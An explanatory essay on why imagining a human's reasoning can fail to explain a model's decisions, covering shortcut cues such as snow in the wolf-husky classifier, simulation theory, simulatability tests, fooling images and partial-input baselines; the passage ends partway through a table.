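# Non-robust features, shortcut cues and the limits of explaining a model's decision by imagining a human's

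## What it means to explain a model by imagining a human decision

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list. Suppose one returns "wolf" for a photograph of a grey animal in a winter landscape, and an observer wants to know why. She sees a long muzzle and upright ears, which would have been enough for her to call the animal a wolf, and concludes that the classifier relied on them too. Such an account, which explains a model's decision by imagining how a person would have decided on the same input, is a *human reconstruction*. People explain AI systems this way all the time. The imagined person and the program often give the same answer, but their reasons can differ.

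A person's reasons for a decision can differ from a model's. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), a paper on explaining a classifier's individual predictions, describes an example. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to see whether people would notice. They used twenty photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On sixty more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" wherever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" everywhere else, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose. The researchers then showed ten predictions to 27 graduate students, who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, and the other two were a husky on snow labelled "wolf" and a wolf without snow labelled "husky". When the researchers asked how the classifier told the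 animals apart, 12 of the 27 students mentioned snow or the background, and 10 of the 27 trusted it to work in the real world. After seeing which parts of the pictures had driven the predictions, 25 named the snow and 3 still trusted the classifier. The sample is small, but more than half the students missed the cue at first, even though two of the ten predictions were mistakes that pointed to it.

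### How a program comes to depend on snow

Nobody wrote a rule about snow into the program. A classifier gets its rule from *training data*, here the twenty photographs with their labels: a procedure adjusts numerical settings until the outputs fit the labels. The settings act on *features*. A feature is a function that turns an input into a number, such as how furry an image is, and a model combines many of them to decide. (Researchers also use the word for a component inside a network, or for the property in the world to which that component responds.) The wolf program took its features from an early layer of Inception, an image network that Google had already trained, and combined them by logistic regression:

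p(wolf | x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁f₁(x) + … + wₙfₙ(x)))

Here x is the photograph, each f is a feature, each w is the weight that training gives to it, and b is a constant. The larger the weighted sum, the closer the probability of "wolf" is to 1. The formula doesn't distinguish features of the animal from features of the ground it stands on. A sum that tracked snow would fit all twenty labels. If the features allowed a sum to track muzzles, that sum would fit them too, so the labels provide no basis for preferring the muzzle.

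A *language model* is a program that takes text and produces text. It too gets its settings from training data, which is a very large amount of writing. For both kinds of program, a *cue* is anything in the input that a decision depends on, whether or not a person can notice it. The wolf program's cue is snow, which is also a *shortcut* because it predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is meant to test.

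Shortcuts rely on *spurious correlations*, statistical links between a cue and a label that hold in one dataset and can fail elsewhere. *Why Should I Trust You?* reports an experiment in which researchers added artificial features to product reviews. In the training data, each feature appeared in 10% of the reviews in one class and 20% in the other. If the classes are of equal size, a training review that contains the feature is twice as likely to come from the second class. In the test data, each feature appeared in 10% of the reviews in both classes, so it gave no information about the class.

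A *dataset artifact* is a correlation created by how people collected or wrote a dataset. The same paper describes one that was not introduced deliberately. A classifier trained to separate newsgroup posts on Christianity from posts on atheism scored 94.0% on held-out posts from the same collection, but only 57.3% on web pages about the two subjects, where guessing would give 50%. The posts included headers and authors' names, which predicted the subject only within that collection. Removing many such features by hand lowered accuracy on the held-out posts to 88.6% and raised accuracy on the web pages to 69.0%.

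Other cues are less familiar. An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change to an input, chosen to alter a model's output while leaving a person's judgement unchanged. A *fooling image* has no evident object in it, but a classifier confidently labels it as containing one. A *non-robust feature* is, informally, a pattern that predicts the label on ordinary data but stops doing so under small adversarial perturbations. Unlike a glitch, it improves the accuracy of a model that uses it.

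### Using one's own mind as the model

Simulation theory, which philosophers developed to explain how people understand one another, describes what the observer of the wolf photograph is doing. Robert Gordon and Jane Heal introduced it in separate papers in 1986, and Alvin Goldman defended it soon afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) illustrates it with a chess player who wants to predict her opponent's next move. She imagines having the opponent's beliefs and goals, uses her own decision-making to reach a decision without acting on it, and attributes that decision to the opponent. On this account, she needs no general laws about how people think and act. The rival view, theory-theory, holds that she does draw on such laws, mostly without being aware of them. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols compared theory-theory to predicting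 an aeroplane's behaviour by calculating from aerodynamics, and simulation to building a model of the aeroplane and trying it out.

According to the simulation theory, people by default attribute their own mental states to others without correction. Gordon's fuller procedure includes "adjustments for relevant differences", but these take effort because people have to keep their own beliefs out of the simulation. The theory therefore predicts egocentric errors, and psychologists have found such errors. One example is the "curse of knowledge", in which people assume that others know what they know.

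Goldman also stated when simulation can succeed without a theory, in a passage that Davies (1994) quotes in *The Mental Simulation Debate*. The simulator's process and initial states must be the same as the target's, or similar in the relevant respects. If both conditions hold, the simulator and the target end up in matching states, and the simulator need not know how the process works.

The likeness condition is the weak point when the target is a machine, as an old objection to the simulation theory shows. Daniel Dennett remarked that if he pretends to be a suspension bridge and wonders what he will do when the wind blows, his answer depends on what he knows of physics, so the "simulation" is really theory. Heal and Goldman conceded that a theory must guide the simulation when the target is radically different, but held that people are similar enough to one another to do without one. Frank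 Jackson replied that the simulator must then at least hold the theory that people are alike. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the likeness must exist but she need not believe in it, just as a pinch of salt dissolves in water without knowing chemistry. That seems right, but it implies that a simulation can run just as smoothly when the likeness is missing, and the simulator cannot tell from the exercise itself that it is.

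The wolf classifier seems more like a bridge than a second chess player, because neither of Goldman's conditions obviously holds. The program starts from pixel values and computes a weighted sum, while the observer starts from a scene with an animal in it and draws on everything she knows about animals. Language models are a harder case, since they are trained largely on text that people wrote and may pick up some human patterns of inference from it. But training rewards similar output, so the claim that a similar process produces that output needs separate evidence. Supposing that the observer was using a theory all along doesn't help either, because her theory would be about how people recognise wolves, not how the program does.

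### Whether people treat AI systems this way

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) offers a reason to expect that they do. Attributing beliefs and goals to people and animals would have been useful for predicting behaviour and detecting threats, and people extend the habit to other things. Children, for example, talk about clouds as if clouds had intentions. This is a conjecture about the habit's origins, and we can infer little from it about what anyone does with a classifier.

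Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, tested the matter more directly. They drew on the simulation literature for their hypothesis that people project their own beliefs onto an AI system unless something corrects them. Participants looked at 89 photographs and chose which of two labels an image classifier had given to each; it had got 59 of them wrong. Some participants also saw a saliency map, which marks the regions of a picture that most influenced the output. A separate group drew the regions that they themselves thought important for a given label. The researchers then modelled a participant's belief with Bayes' rule:

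P(c | e, x) ∝ p(e | c, x) · P(c | x)

The last term is what a person expects the classifier to do with photograph x before seeing any explanation. The term before it measures how well the map e matches the one the person would have drawn to justify label c. The product of the two terms, scaled so that the probabilities of the two labels sum to 1, is the person's belief that the classifier chose c.

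The model's predictions correlated strongly with the participants' answers (Spearman's ρ = .86). This is stronger evidence for the account of how people read an explanation than for the account of what they believe beforehand, because Yang and colleagues took those beliefs from the answers of participants who saw no map. Still, the middle term has the uncomfortable implication that a person interprets an explanation of a model's decision through another human reconstruction, the explanation she would have given.

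Related evidence comes from how people judge language models' competence. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) showed people how a model had answered one question and asked whether this changed how likely they thought it was to answer another correctly. They collected 18,972 such judgements across 79 tasks. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions changed nobody's mind, but when people did change their estimates, they did so in consistent and predictable ways. The researchers liken this to judging another person's expertise, where someone who can do college physics can presumably do elementary mathematics but may or may not know Japanese literature.

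A model that can answer hard questions may still fail easier ones. Vafa and colleagues imagine one that answers multivariable calculus questions correctly but fails at single-variable calculus, which would be very odd in a student. When the stakes were high, the largest models they evaluated, including GPT-4, could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people would choose to give them, because a short interaction had made people overconfident. Those models are now old. The study also concerns where people expect a model to succeed, rather than how they explain its decisions, but in both cases people assume that the model is like a human.

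### Three ways for a cue to defeat a reconstruction

When we explain a model's decision by imagining a human's, we can miss cues the model uses. We miss them for different reasons, which call for different remedies. The grouping below is for convenience and does not come from any of the works named here.

A person could notice some cues but would not think of them, such as snow or the authors' names in the newsgroup posts. Gordon's adjustments can repair a reconstruction that misses such a cue. If the observer learns what the twenty training photographs looked like, she can imagine having only those to go by, and then snow is a sensible cue to use.

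Sometimes a person can see a cue but cannot interpret it. A jumble of characters in a request may change a language model's response, even though every character is visible on the screen. Similarly, an observer can see the pattern in some fooling images without knowing why it should count as a starfish. If the observer imagines making the decision from such a cue, they reach no decision. Heal placed the limit of simulation at about this point. She held that simulation works for transitions between thoughts that make rational sense, but that predicting a drug's mental effects requires information about the drug. Predicting the effect of a cue that people cannot interpret requires information about the model in much the same way.

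Sometimes a person cannot perceive the cue. An adversarial perturbation can be so slight that the photographs before and after it look identical. Imagining a human's decision then fails even earlier, at Goldman's requirement of similar initial states, because the observer has no perception of the cue to start from. Many non-robust features are probably imperceptible in this way. Whether people can perceive a particular pattern has to be tested, and the answer may depend on who they are and how long they look.

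### Predicting the output and knowing the reason

An observer who assumes the program relies on muzzles and ears will expect it to name the correct animal in all ten of the predictions the students saw, and she will be right about eight. Without the two odd photographs, she would be right every time, even though her explanation is entirely false. Her error matters when the pictures change, because she will expect the program to recognize wolves photographed in July, when there is no snow, and it will label them huskies.

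Conversely, an observer might well fail to predict a model's output but, once given the reason for it, recognise it as the sort of reason she would have herself. For example, *Why Should I Trust You?* reports that Inception labelled an acoustic guitar "electric guitar", with a probability of 0.32 against 0.24 for the correct label, and that the explanation pointed to the fretboard.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, give the general reason for keeping the two claims apart. Many different algorithms can carry out the same task, so success at the task does not show which one a system uses. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, make the point using the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of analysis. The first level describes which inputs go with which outputs, the second how the system represents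 those inputs and what steps it takes with them, and the third how all this is implemented in a physical or software medium. A reconstruction that predicts well is right about something at the first level, but saying that the model used the muzzle and ears is a claim about the second.

Establishing a claim of that sort requires finding a cause, and the direct way to do that is to intervene. For example, an investigator can replace the snow with grass, leave the animal as it was, and run the program again. If the label changes from "wolf" to "husky", the background made the difference. Researchers can also intervene on the activity inside a network. The great advantage of intervention over simulation is that the investigator does not have to resemble what she investigates. She does need a candidate cause to test, and imagining a human decision is an easy way to find one.

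Predictions can still be evidence about reasons. Williams and colleagues warn against dismissing them and recommend searching for edge cases and patterns of breakdown that are characteristic of one algorithm rather than another. A single photograph of a husky on snow can show whether the model relies on the snow or the muzzle, which eight ordinary photographs cannot do, however often the observer predicts the model's answers correctly.

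## Turning the reconstruction into a prediction and scoring it

When an observer imagines a reason for a model's output after seeing it, the reason usually fits because she made it up to fit. To test the reason, she writes it down, predicts what the model would do with new or altered inputs if that reason were the real one, and then runs the model and counts the correct predictions. For example, if the wolf classifier went by muzzle and ears, it would label a husky on snow "husky" and a wolf on summer grass "wolf". Both predictions would fail, because the classifier relies on snow in the background.

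The count means little until she compares it with the score of someone who has no theory about the model and simply solves the task, which here means naming the animals. On the ten outputs the graduate students saw, the muzzle theory scores eight, no better than naming every animal correctly. A better theory could have beaten that score only on the model's two mistakes.

### Forward and counterfactual simulation

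A *simulator* is a person or language model that tries to predict the outputs of a program, called the *target model*. *Simulatability* is how well the simulator can predict those outputs. Researchers often measure it with and without an explanation of the target model to see whether the explanation helps.

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed two tasks for this purpose. In *forward simulation*, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and says what must change in the input for the model to give a different output. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) changed the second task by editing the inputs themselves and asking people to predict the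 model's output for the edited version, which is easier to run at scale than asking people to invent edits.

One test item was a line from a film review, "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", which the model had labelled positive. The edited version read "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". Someone who imagines reading either line would probably take it for a complaint, but the model labelled the second positive as well. Before participants saw any explanation, three of their six predictions for this edit were right. Another edit changed "bittersweet" to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid", and the model's output switched from positive to negative. Only 7 of 13 responses predicted the switch, even with explanations. Because these edits change several words at once, a wrong prediction shows that the participant's idea of the model is faulty,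 but not which word exposed the fault.

Hase and Bansal also identified ways a participant can score well without understanding the model. If the test items are the same ones that came with explanations, the explanations may reveal the answers. If participants may skip items, an explanation that covers only a few cases can look better than it is. For a human reconstruction, the most important loophole is that the target model is usually right. Their two models labelled about 81% of film reviews and 83% of income records correctly, so on an ordinary sample a participant could have ignored the model, answered the question herself and done well. They closed this loophole in the forward test by choosing items so that correct positive, correct negative, false positive and false negative outputs were equally common. Always giving the true label then scores 50%. In the counterfactual test, half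 of the edits left the output unchanged, so always answering "no change" also scores 50%.

Under these conditions their participants, 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics, averaged 63% on the reviews and 71% on the income records before they saw explanations. In the forward test, they had first studied 16 examples of the model's outputs. Most of the explanations made no reliable difference. The participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did", and the researchers found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. The confidence intervals are wide, but an observer's feeling that she understands the model clearly cannot replace her prediction score.

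### A worked example with two cues

A simple calculation shows how high a false reconstruction can score. Suppose that a task has two labels and that every input contains two cues. People can see one cue, which points to the true label 90% of the time, but not the other, which points to it 95% of the time. The cues are independent given the true label. The model follows only the hidden cue, and the person follows only the visible one.

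The two agree when both cues are right or both are wrong:

0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86

An observer who predicts the model's decisions by imagining her own is therefore right on 86% of inputs, although she is wrong about the reason on all of them.

When the model is wrong, the hidden cue points to the wrong label, and the person agrees with the model only if the visible cue also points to the wrong label, which happens 10% of the time. On the other 90% of the model's errors, she predicts the correct label. If the hidden cue matches the label only half the time in a new dataset, the person still finds the true label 90% of the time, but her agreement with the model drops to 0.90 × 0.50 + 0.10 × 0.50, or 50%.

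One formula covers all these cases. If r is the share of the sample that the model gets right, a the simulator's agreement with the model on those inputs, and e her agreement on the model's errors, then

score = r·a + (1 − r)·e

Here a stays at 0.90 and e at 0.10, while r falls from 0.95 on ordinary data to 0.50 on the new data. The same calculation gives the scores of two other simulators, one who always knows the true label but knows nothing about the model, and one who has discovered the hidden cue.

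| Sample | Follows the visible cue | Gives the true label | Knows the hidden cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 86% | 95% | 100% |
| The model's correct outputs only | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| The model's errors only | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| Correct outputs and errors in equal number | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| New data, hidden cue uninformative | 50% | 50% | 100% |

On ordinary data, the false reconstruction predicts the model less accurately than someone would by simply doing the task well, and the true account beats the false one by only 14 points. On the model's errors, the gap is 90 points. A hundred ordinary inputs would contain about five errors, so most of an ordinary test consists of inputs on which almost any sensible theory succeeds. The ideal test inputs would be those on which the two cues conflict, but the observer cannot pick them out without knowing that the hidden cue exists.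 The best tests available to her are the model's errors, which she can find using only the labels, and data from another place or season, where she can hope the change breaks whatever the model relies on.

A statistic called error consistency removes the agreement that accuracy alone produces. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of unusual images for vision models trained on web-scale data, gives it as

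κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is how often two observers are both right or both wrong, and p_e is how often that would happen by chance. In the worked example both numbers are 0.86, so κ is 0, and the impressive agreement comes entirely from two deciders who are mostly accurate. For real people and the vision models in *LAION-C*, κ lies between about 0.15 and 0.45, where 1 is the maximum. People and models thus share more errors than two unrelated cues would lead them to, but a long way from all. (With more than two labels, both can be wrong and still give different answers, so κ measures how similar the errors are and not how well one party predicts the other.)

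Shared errors do not prove a shared cue either, because the simple calculation of chance agreement assumes that errors are independent, and often they are not. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, a study of classifiers for magnified photographs of skin, reports 823 images that every model misclassified. If every image had been equally easy to get wrong, the expected number would have been between 0 and about 3. The researchers say the cause could be something in the images themselves, biases from training, or dependence between models that share training data and designs. A blurred photograph can mislead a person and a model even if they use different cues. An observer who agrees with the model on 30% of its errors, where the example would lead her to expect 10%, should check whether those inputs are simply hard before she treats the agreement as evidence for her theory.

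### Asking people to think like a machine

Images that seem meaningless are a severe test for a person simulating a classifier, because she has no obvious right answer to fall back on. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told people about a machine that names what is in pictures and sometimes gives surprising answers, then showed them such pictures and asked them to "think like a machine" and work out its answer. Across eight experiments, they recruited 1,800 participants and used several published sets of images, all made to fool classifiers without human vision in mind.

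The first experiment used 48 fooling images made for AlexNet, an influential 2012 image classifier, by an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies images and selects among them. Participants saw each image with two labels, AlexNet's and one drawn at random from the labels of the other 47 images. They chose AlexNet's label 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. For 45 of the 48 images, most participants chose AlexNet's label.

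Choosing between two labels can be easy, since a golden blob's colour is enough to pick "bagel" over "pinwheel". To address this, Zhou and Firestone used AlexNet's top two labels for each image in their second experiment ("bagel" and "pretzel" for the blob). Most people still tended to choose the first. The third experiment displayed all 48 labels at once. Further experiments used patterns like coloured television static, handwritten digits with a few altered pixels, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer-generated objects with deceptive surface textures. In every experiment, between 81% and 98% of participants agreed with the machine's classifications more often than chance would predict.

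The 48-label test had two versions. One group had to guess the machine's answer. The other group was asked "What is this?", with no mention of thinking like a machine, and picked the label they would use themselves. In the first group 88% of people scored above chance, and in the second 90% did. The second group, who only solved the task, provides the baseline that any such score needs, and they did as well as the people who were trying to simulate the machine.

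Zhou and Firestone take this as a sign of general agreement between human and machine classification. That is a fair reading, and a simulation theorist would welcome it, because where a person and the model are alike, she can predict its answer by giving her own. But this reading leaves no reason to think that the participants had any insight into how the machine differs from them, and a person needs that insight when the model's answer differs from hers.

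The researchers also doubted that their result extends to every adversarial image. Some attacks make thousands of tiny changes across a whole picture, as in a well-known photograph of a panda that a network labels "gibbon". They did not expect people to see the gibbon, even with only two labels to choose from. In many such images, the changes are too small to affect how a monitor displays any pixel. The researchers therefore attributed the expected failure to the limits of eyes and screens rather than to the concepts people use to recognise objects. Whichever is responsible, an observer cannot use the cue to reconstruct the network's decision.

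### How foils and image selection change the score

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, began by questioning how to count agreement. With 48 labels, chance is one match in 48 images. Participants counted as agreeing with the machine above chance whether they matched it on two images or all 48, and half of those with exactly one match were added to the total. By that method, people who picked labels at random would show 45% agreement, because about 26% would get two or more matches and another 37% would get exactly one. None of the 335 people who took the two versions of the 48-label test matched the machine on even half the images.

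The researchers recalculated each experiment's result as the average share of images for which a participant chose the machine's label. The table shows their figures beside the original ones.

| Images | Choices offered | Chance | Participants above chance | Mean agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 fooling images | Machine's label, random label | 50% | 98% | 74% |
| Same images | Machine's first and second choices | 50% | 91% | 62% |
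| Same images | All 48 labels | 2% | 88% | 10% |
| Same images, "What is this?" | All 48 labels | 2% | 90% | 10% |
| Television static | Eight images for one label | 12.5% | 81% | 29% |
| Altered digits | Nine other digits | 11% | 89% | 16% |
| Photographs with a noise patch | Machine's label, random label | 50% | 87% | 73% |
| Computer-generated objects | Machine's label, random label | 50% | 83% | 60% |

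Both columns are correct. The fourth shows how many people did any better than guessing, and the fifth shows how far a person's prediction can be trusted, which is what matters to anyone relying on a reconstruction. With 48 labels to choose from, 10% agreement is better than guessing, but nine predictions in ten are still wrong.

Agreement on individual images also varied widely around the average. A few of the 48, such as one of a chain-link fence, plainly show the labelled object. Others have a feature that fits the label but also fits several other labels. Agreement was at or below chance on 21 of the 48. For about three quarters of the images, people's most common choice was not the machine's label, which on average ranked ninth or tenth among their choices. Dujmović and colleagues concluded that most participants were making educated guesses from superficial features like colour and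 curvature, and ran five experiments of their own to see what happens when such guesses stop working.

A *foil* is a wrong label offered beside the network's. In the first experiment, the researchers took ten of the fooling images and gave participants four labels for each. One group got three random foils per image and chose the network's label 49.8% of the time, about twice the 25% expected from guessing. The other group got foils that the researchers had picked because they shared a visible feature with the image. For example, a glowing orange curve that the network labelled "volcano" appeared with "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Agreement in this group was only 28.5%. Both groups saw the same images, labelled by the same network, which was over 99% confident in each label out of a thousand possible ones.

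The second experiment varied the images. The algorithm had produced five fooling images for each label, and the researchers asked 100 people which of the five looked most like the object and which looked least like it. New participants agreed with the machine's labels far more often than chance when shown the most similar images, and less often than chance when shown the least similar ones. Some difference was inevitable because the images had been selected using human judgments of similarity. But the network was equally confident about both sets, so whatever led it to classify an image as a penguin was also present in images where people couldn't see one.

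In a third experiment, people chose from ten labels for four kinds of fooling image. Agreement was about 26% for images made against networks trained on photographs, but near chance for images made against networks trained on handwritten digits. In a fourth experiment, the researchers generated static-like images with a standard method and asked people which of three fitted a given label. People did no better than chance overall, and they did not reliably beat chance on any single image.

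Images that fool one network may exploit a quirk of that network, so for the fifth experiment the researchers selected 20 images to which at least nine out of ten networks gave the same label. People agreed with that label more often than chance when the foils were random and less often than chance when the foils resembled the image. With the resembling foils, two randomly chosen networks agreed on over 90% of the images, while a network and a person agreed on about 10%. The second figure is low partly because the researchers based those foils on what 20 other people had said the images looked like. Even so, people described the images very differently from the label the networks agreed on.

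Zhou and Firestone can still claim that people's impressions carry some information about a classifier's labels, even for images that look meaningless. The 74% in their first experiment is a true average, and 10% with 48 labels is nearly five times what guessing gives. Dujmović and colleagues can claim that this information is mostly coarse, enough to rule out some labels but seldom enough to find the right one, and that for some images there is none. They also conclude that people and these networks categorise objects in fundamentally different ways. They reject poor eyesight as the main explanation because the same algorithm made the images on which people agreed with the network and the ones on which they disagreed. Networks also fail when an object's colour or pose changes in ways people can plainly see.

 

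Disagreements deserve more weight than agreements. A person and a network can agree because they happen to respond to an image in roughly the same way, but if the network confidently labels an image in which people see nothing, the human reconstruction is wrong for that image.

### Language models as simulators

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to use language models as simulators instead. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) examines what the resulting scores measure. The target models classified film reviews as positive or negative, news by topic, short texts by emotion and biographies by profession. Four language models served as simulators. As in the tests with undergraduates, the researchers balanced the samples so that the target model was right on half of the texts.

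In the condition with the least information, a simulator received the task description, the class names and the text to label, but no explanation and no outputs from the target model. Scores still exceeded 0.7 on several datasets.

Always giving the true label would score only 0.5 on such a sample, so a simulator that scores 0.7 must have reproduced some of the target model's errors. With r at 0.5, the formula from the worked example becomes 0.7 = 0.5a + 0.5e, so e = 1.4 − a. Since a cannot be greater than 1, e must be at least 0.4. The simulator therefore reproduced at least 40% of the errors, and more if it missed any of the correct outputs, whereas the person with the visible cue reproduced 10%.

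The simulator could share the errors of a model it had no information about, probably because the same texts mislead both. For the biographies and one of the emotion datasets, the researchers deliberately chose classes that the target models tend to confuse, such as dentist, physician and surgeon. A physician's biography that mostly describes operations might lead almost any reader to answer "surgeon", and some of the dataset's labels may be wrong. This complicates the advice to score on errors. A reconstruction that predicts 40% of a model's errors sounds perceptive, but a simulator with no knowledge of the model can do the same, so scores on errors also need to be compared with a task-solver's.

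The opposite happened on one set of film reviews, half of which the target model had got wrong. In the barest condition, every simulator matched the true labels more than 90% of the time, but across conditions the simulators matched the target model only 45% to 53% of the time. They predicted the model poorly because they gave the correct label to many reviews that it had got wrong.

Giving the simulators more information changed their scores little. For three of the four, the most helpful kind of explanation generally added one to three points, and the fourth did worse with explanations than without. Poché and colleagues also told one simulator that its goal was to reproduce another classifier's output, "even when you would otherwise disagree", which generally lowered its score. People did no better at predicting AlexNet when they tried to think like a machine, possibly for a similar reason,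 which is that the instruction alone gives no indication of when to depart from one's own answer. Poché and colleagues hypothesize that the simulators mostly solve the task from prior knowledge, but add that their evidence does not establish that the explanations go unused.

Hiding the class names behind labels like "Class_0" prevents the simulator from answering from the names alone, but an explanation can then raise the score just by revealing which class is which. The researchers demonstrated this with a dummy explanation that only named the class. It beat every genuine method they compared it with, although it contained no information about how the target model decides.

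Poché and colleagues recommend including a dummy of that kind in any test with hidden names, and over-sampling the target model's errors. A score on an over-sampled set no longer estimates how often predictions will come true in use, but an observer can recover that estimate by measuring a and e separately and substituting the model's ordinary accuracy for r in the formula. They also advise using several simulators, preferably capable ones, and reporting each one's results separately. Each test should be repeated enough to give stable estimates, and the report should include the size of each difference as well as its statistical significance.

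They also recommend using tasks that are new or hard enough that a simulator cannot solve them from prior knowledge. Explanations made the clearest difference on texts with easily confused emotions, where the simulators did worse unaided. Most of these tasks were probably in the simulators' training data. None of the simulators had more than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable settings of a network) or reasoned step by step before answering, so larger models might make better use of what they learn about a target.

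## Checking whether the data can be solved without the evidence a person would use

An observer can search the data for hidden cues even if she doesn't yet suspect one. She removes the evidence a person would need to answer and checks whether a program can still predict the labels from what remains. If it can, the data contain cues that she would miss by imagining how a person would answer.

A model trained or tested on such stripped inputs is a *partial-input baseline*. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the procedure in four steps. The researcher chooses which part of the input to keep, cuts every training and test example down to that part, trains a model from scratch on the reduced training set, and tests it on the reduced test set. She then compares its score with that of a model that sees the full input, and with what she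 could get by guessing or by always giving the most common label. With the wolf photographs, she could paint over the animals and train a classifier on the backgrounds. It would probably do as well as the original, which relied on the snow.

Researchers who study large language models often withhold part of the input from an already trained model instead of training a new one on the partial input. This is quicker, but it measures what the model can already do without the evidence, not what a model could learn from the dataset.

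### Language inference without the premise

The best-known results date from 2018 and concern *natural language inference*. In this task, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies the hypothesis as definitely true given the premise (entailment), possibly true (neutral) or definitely false (contradiction). One premise in SNLI, a large dataset for this task, is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." The entailed hypothesis is "There are at least three people on a loading dock." The neutral hypothesis is that she is selling the sticks to provide for her family, and the contradictory one is that she is not taking money for them. A person compares each hypothesis with the premise, so anyone imagining a human's decision will assume that a successful model does too.

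In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only single words and pairs of adjacent words as features. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label and 86.5% for the best full-input model they tested. On MultiNLI, a more varied dataset, it scored 53.9% on the kinds of text it was trained on and 52.3% on other kinds, while always giving the most common label would score about 35% on each.

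In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tested a neural network that saw only the hypothesis on ten datasets. On six of them it beat always guessing the most common label, with 69.0% accuracy on SNLI. On one dataset it scored 86.6%, higher than the best published result for models that saw both sentences (80.6%). On the other four it did no better than guessing the most common label, so the weakness depended on the dataset and not just on the task.

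To find the words that gave the label away, Poliak and colleagues calculated

p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w)

which is the share of hypotheses containing word w that have label l. In the SNLI hypotheses they counted, "Nobody" appeared 52 times, always in a contradiction. "Sleeping" appeared 108 times, 88% of them in contradictions, and "cat" 49 times, 84% in contradictions. "Tall" pointed to neutral (93% of 44) and "instrument" to entailment (90% of 20).

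These words come from the way people wrote the dataset. Crowd workers saw a photo caption and had to write one hypothesis for each label, and they seem to have found quick ways to do it. Someone who is asleep cannot be doing whatever the caption describes, so "sleeping" contradicts almost any activity. Many photographs showed dogs, which probably explains why workers wrote about cats in contradictions. For entailment, workers replaced "guitar" with "instrument" or "dog" with "animal". For neutral, they added a plausible detail or a purpose, which made those sentences longer. Counting punctuation marks as words, half the neutral hypotheses had nine or more words, while 60% of the entailed ones had seven or fewer. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the instructions encouraged some of this, because the worked example turned two running dogs into "animals outdoors" for entailment and added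 "to catch a stick" for neutral.

Other datasets had other artifacts. In one, a program had replaced words in existing sentences, and the bad replacements often left the sentence ungrammatical. Poliak and colleagues checked 50 hypotheses from each class that their model had labelled correctly, and found that 88% of the "entailed" hypotheses were grammatical but only 20% of the "not entailed" ones were. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on data written by language models.

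Individual SNLI examples look correct to a reader who checks them one at a time. For instance, a sentence saying that nobody is outside contradicts a premise about people in a park. The pattern appears only when someone counts across thousands of examples, as training in effect does.

### Multiple-choice questions without the question

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave twelve language models the answer options from multiple-choice tests without the questions. Random guessing among four options scores 25% on average. On ARC, a test of school science, GPT-5 chose the right option 55.7% of the time. Other models that reasoned before answering scored from 44.4% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) to 53.5% (Gemini 2.5 Flash). On MMLU, which covers college subjects, GPT-5 Mini scored 49.2% and Claude 3.5 Haiku 38.9%.

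Some of this success came from crude cues. One question asked what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. Gemini 2.5 Pro was given only the answer options, which were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. It correctly chose the engine because it was the only item that does not belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model picked the bottle as the odd one out and got the question wrong.

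More often, the models wrote that they had ruled out options that were false in themselves, or had worked out what the question probably was and answered that, much as a good student might. When a model guessed at the missing ARC question and then chose the right option, its guess matched the real question in meaning 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose a wrong option. Balepur and colleagues conclude that success without the question is not always a flaw in the model or the test. Their evidence is only suggestive, because a model's written reasoning may not describe how it reached its answer, and some of the questions may have been in its training data. Still, it weakens the inference that a dataset solvable without the evidence must be solvable by a superficial trick. Some of the 2018 results need the same caution. One of the ten datasets asked whether "Experts were sentient"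 followed from a premise, and anyone who knows what an expert is can answer that without reading the premise.

### Visual and medical questions without the image

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of late 2025 questions about images without attaching the images or mentioning that they were missing. The table's no-image percentages come from the researchers' counts of correct answers. The chance levels assume that every question has the full number of options, five for the first two benchmarks and four for the third.

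| Benchmark | Chance | GPT-5.1, without / with images | Gemini 2.5 Pro, without / with | Gemini 3 Pro, without / with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 20% | 43.8% / 61.5% | 44.9% / 63.5% | 32.1% / 68.8% |
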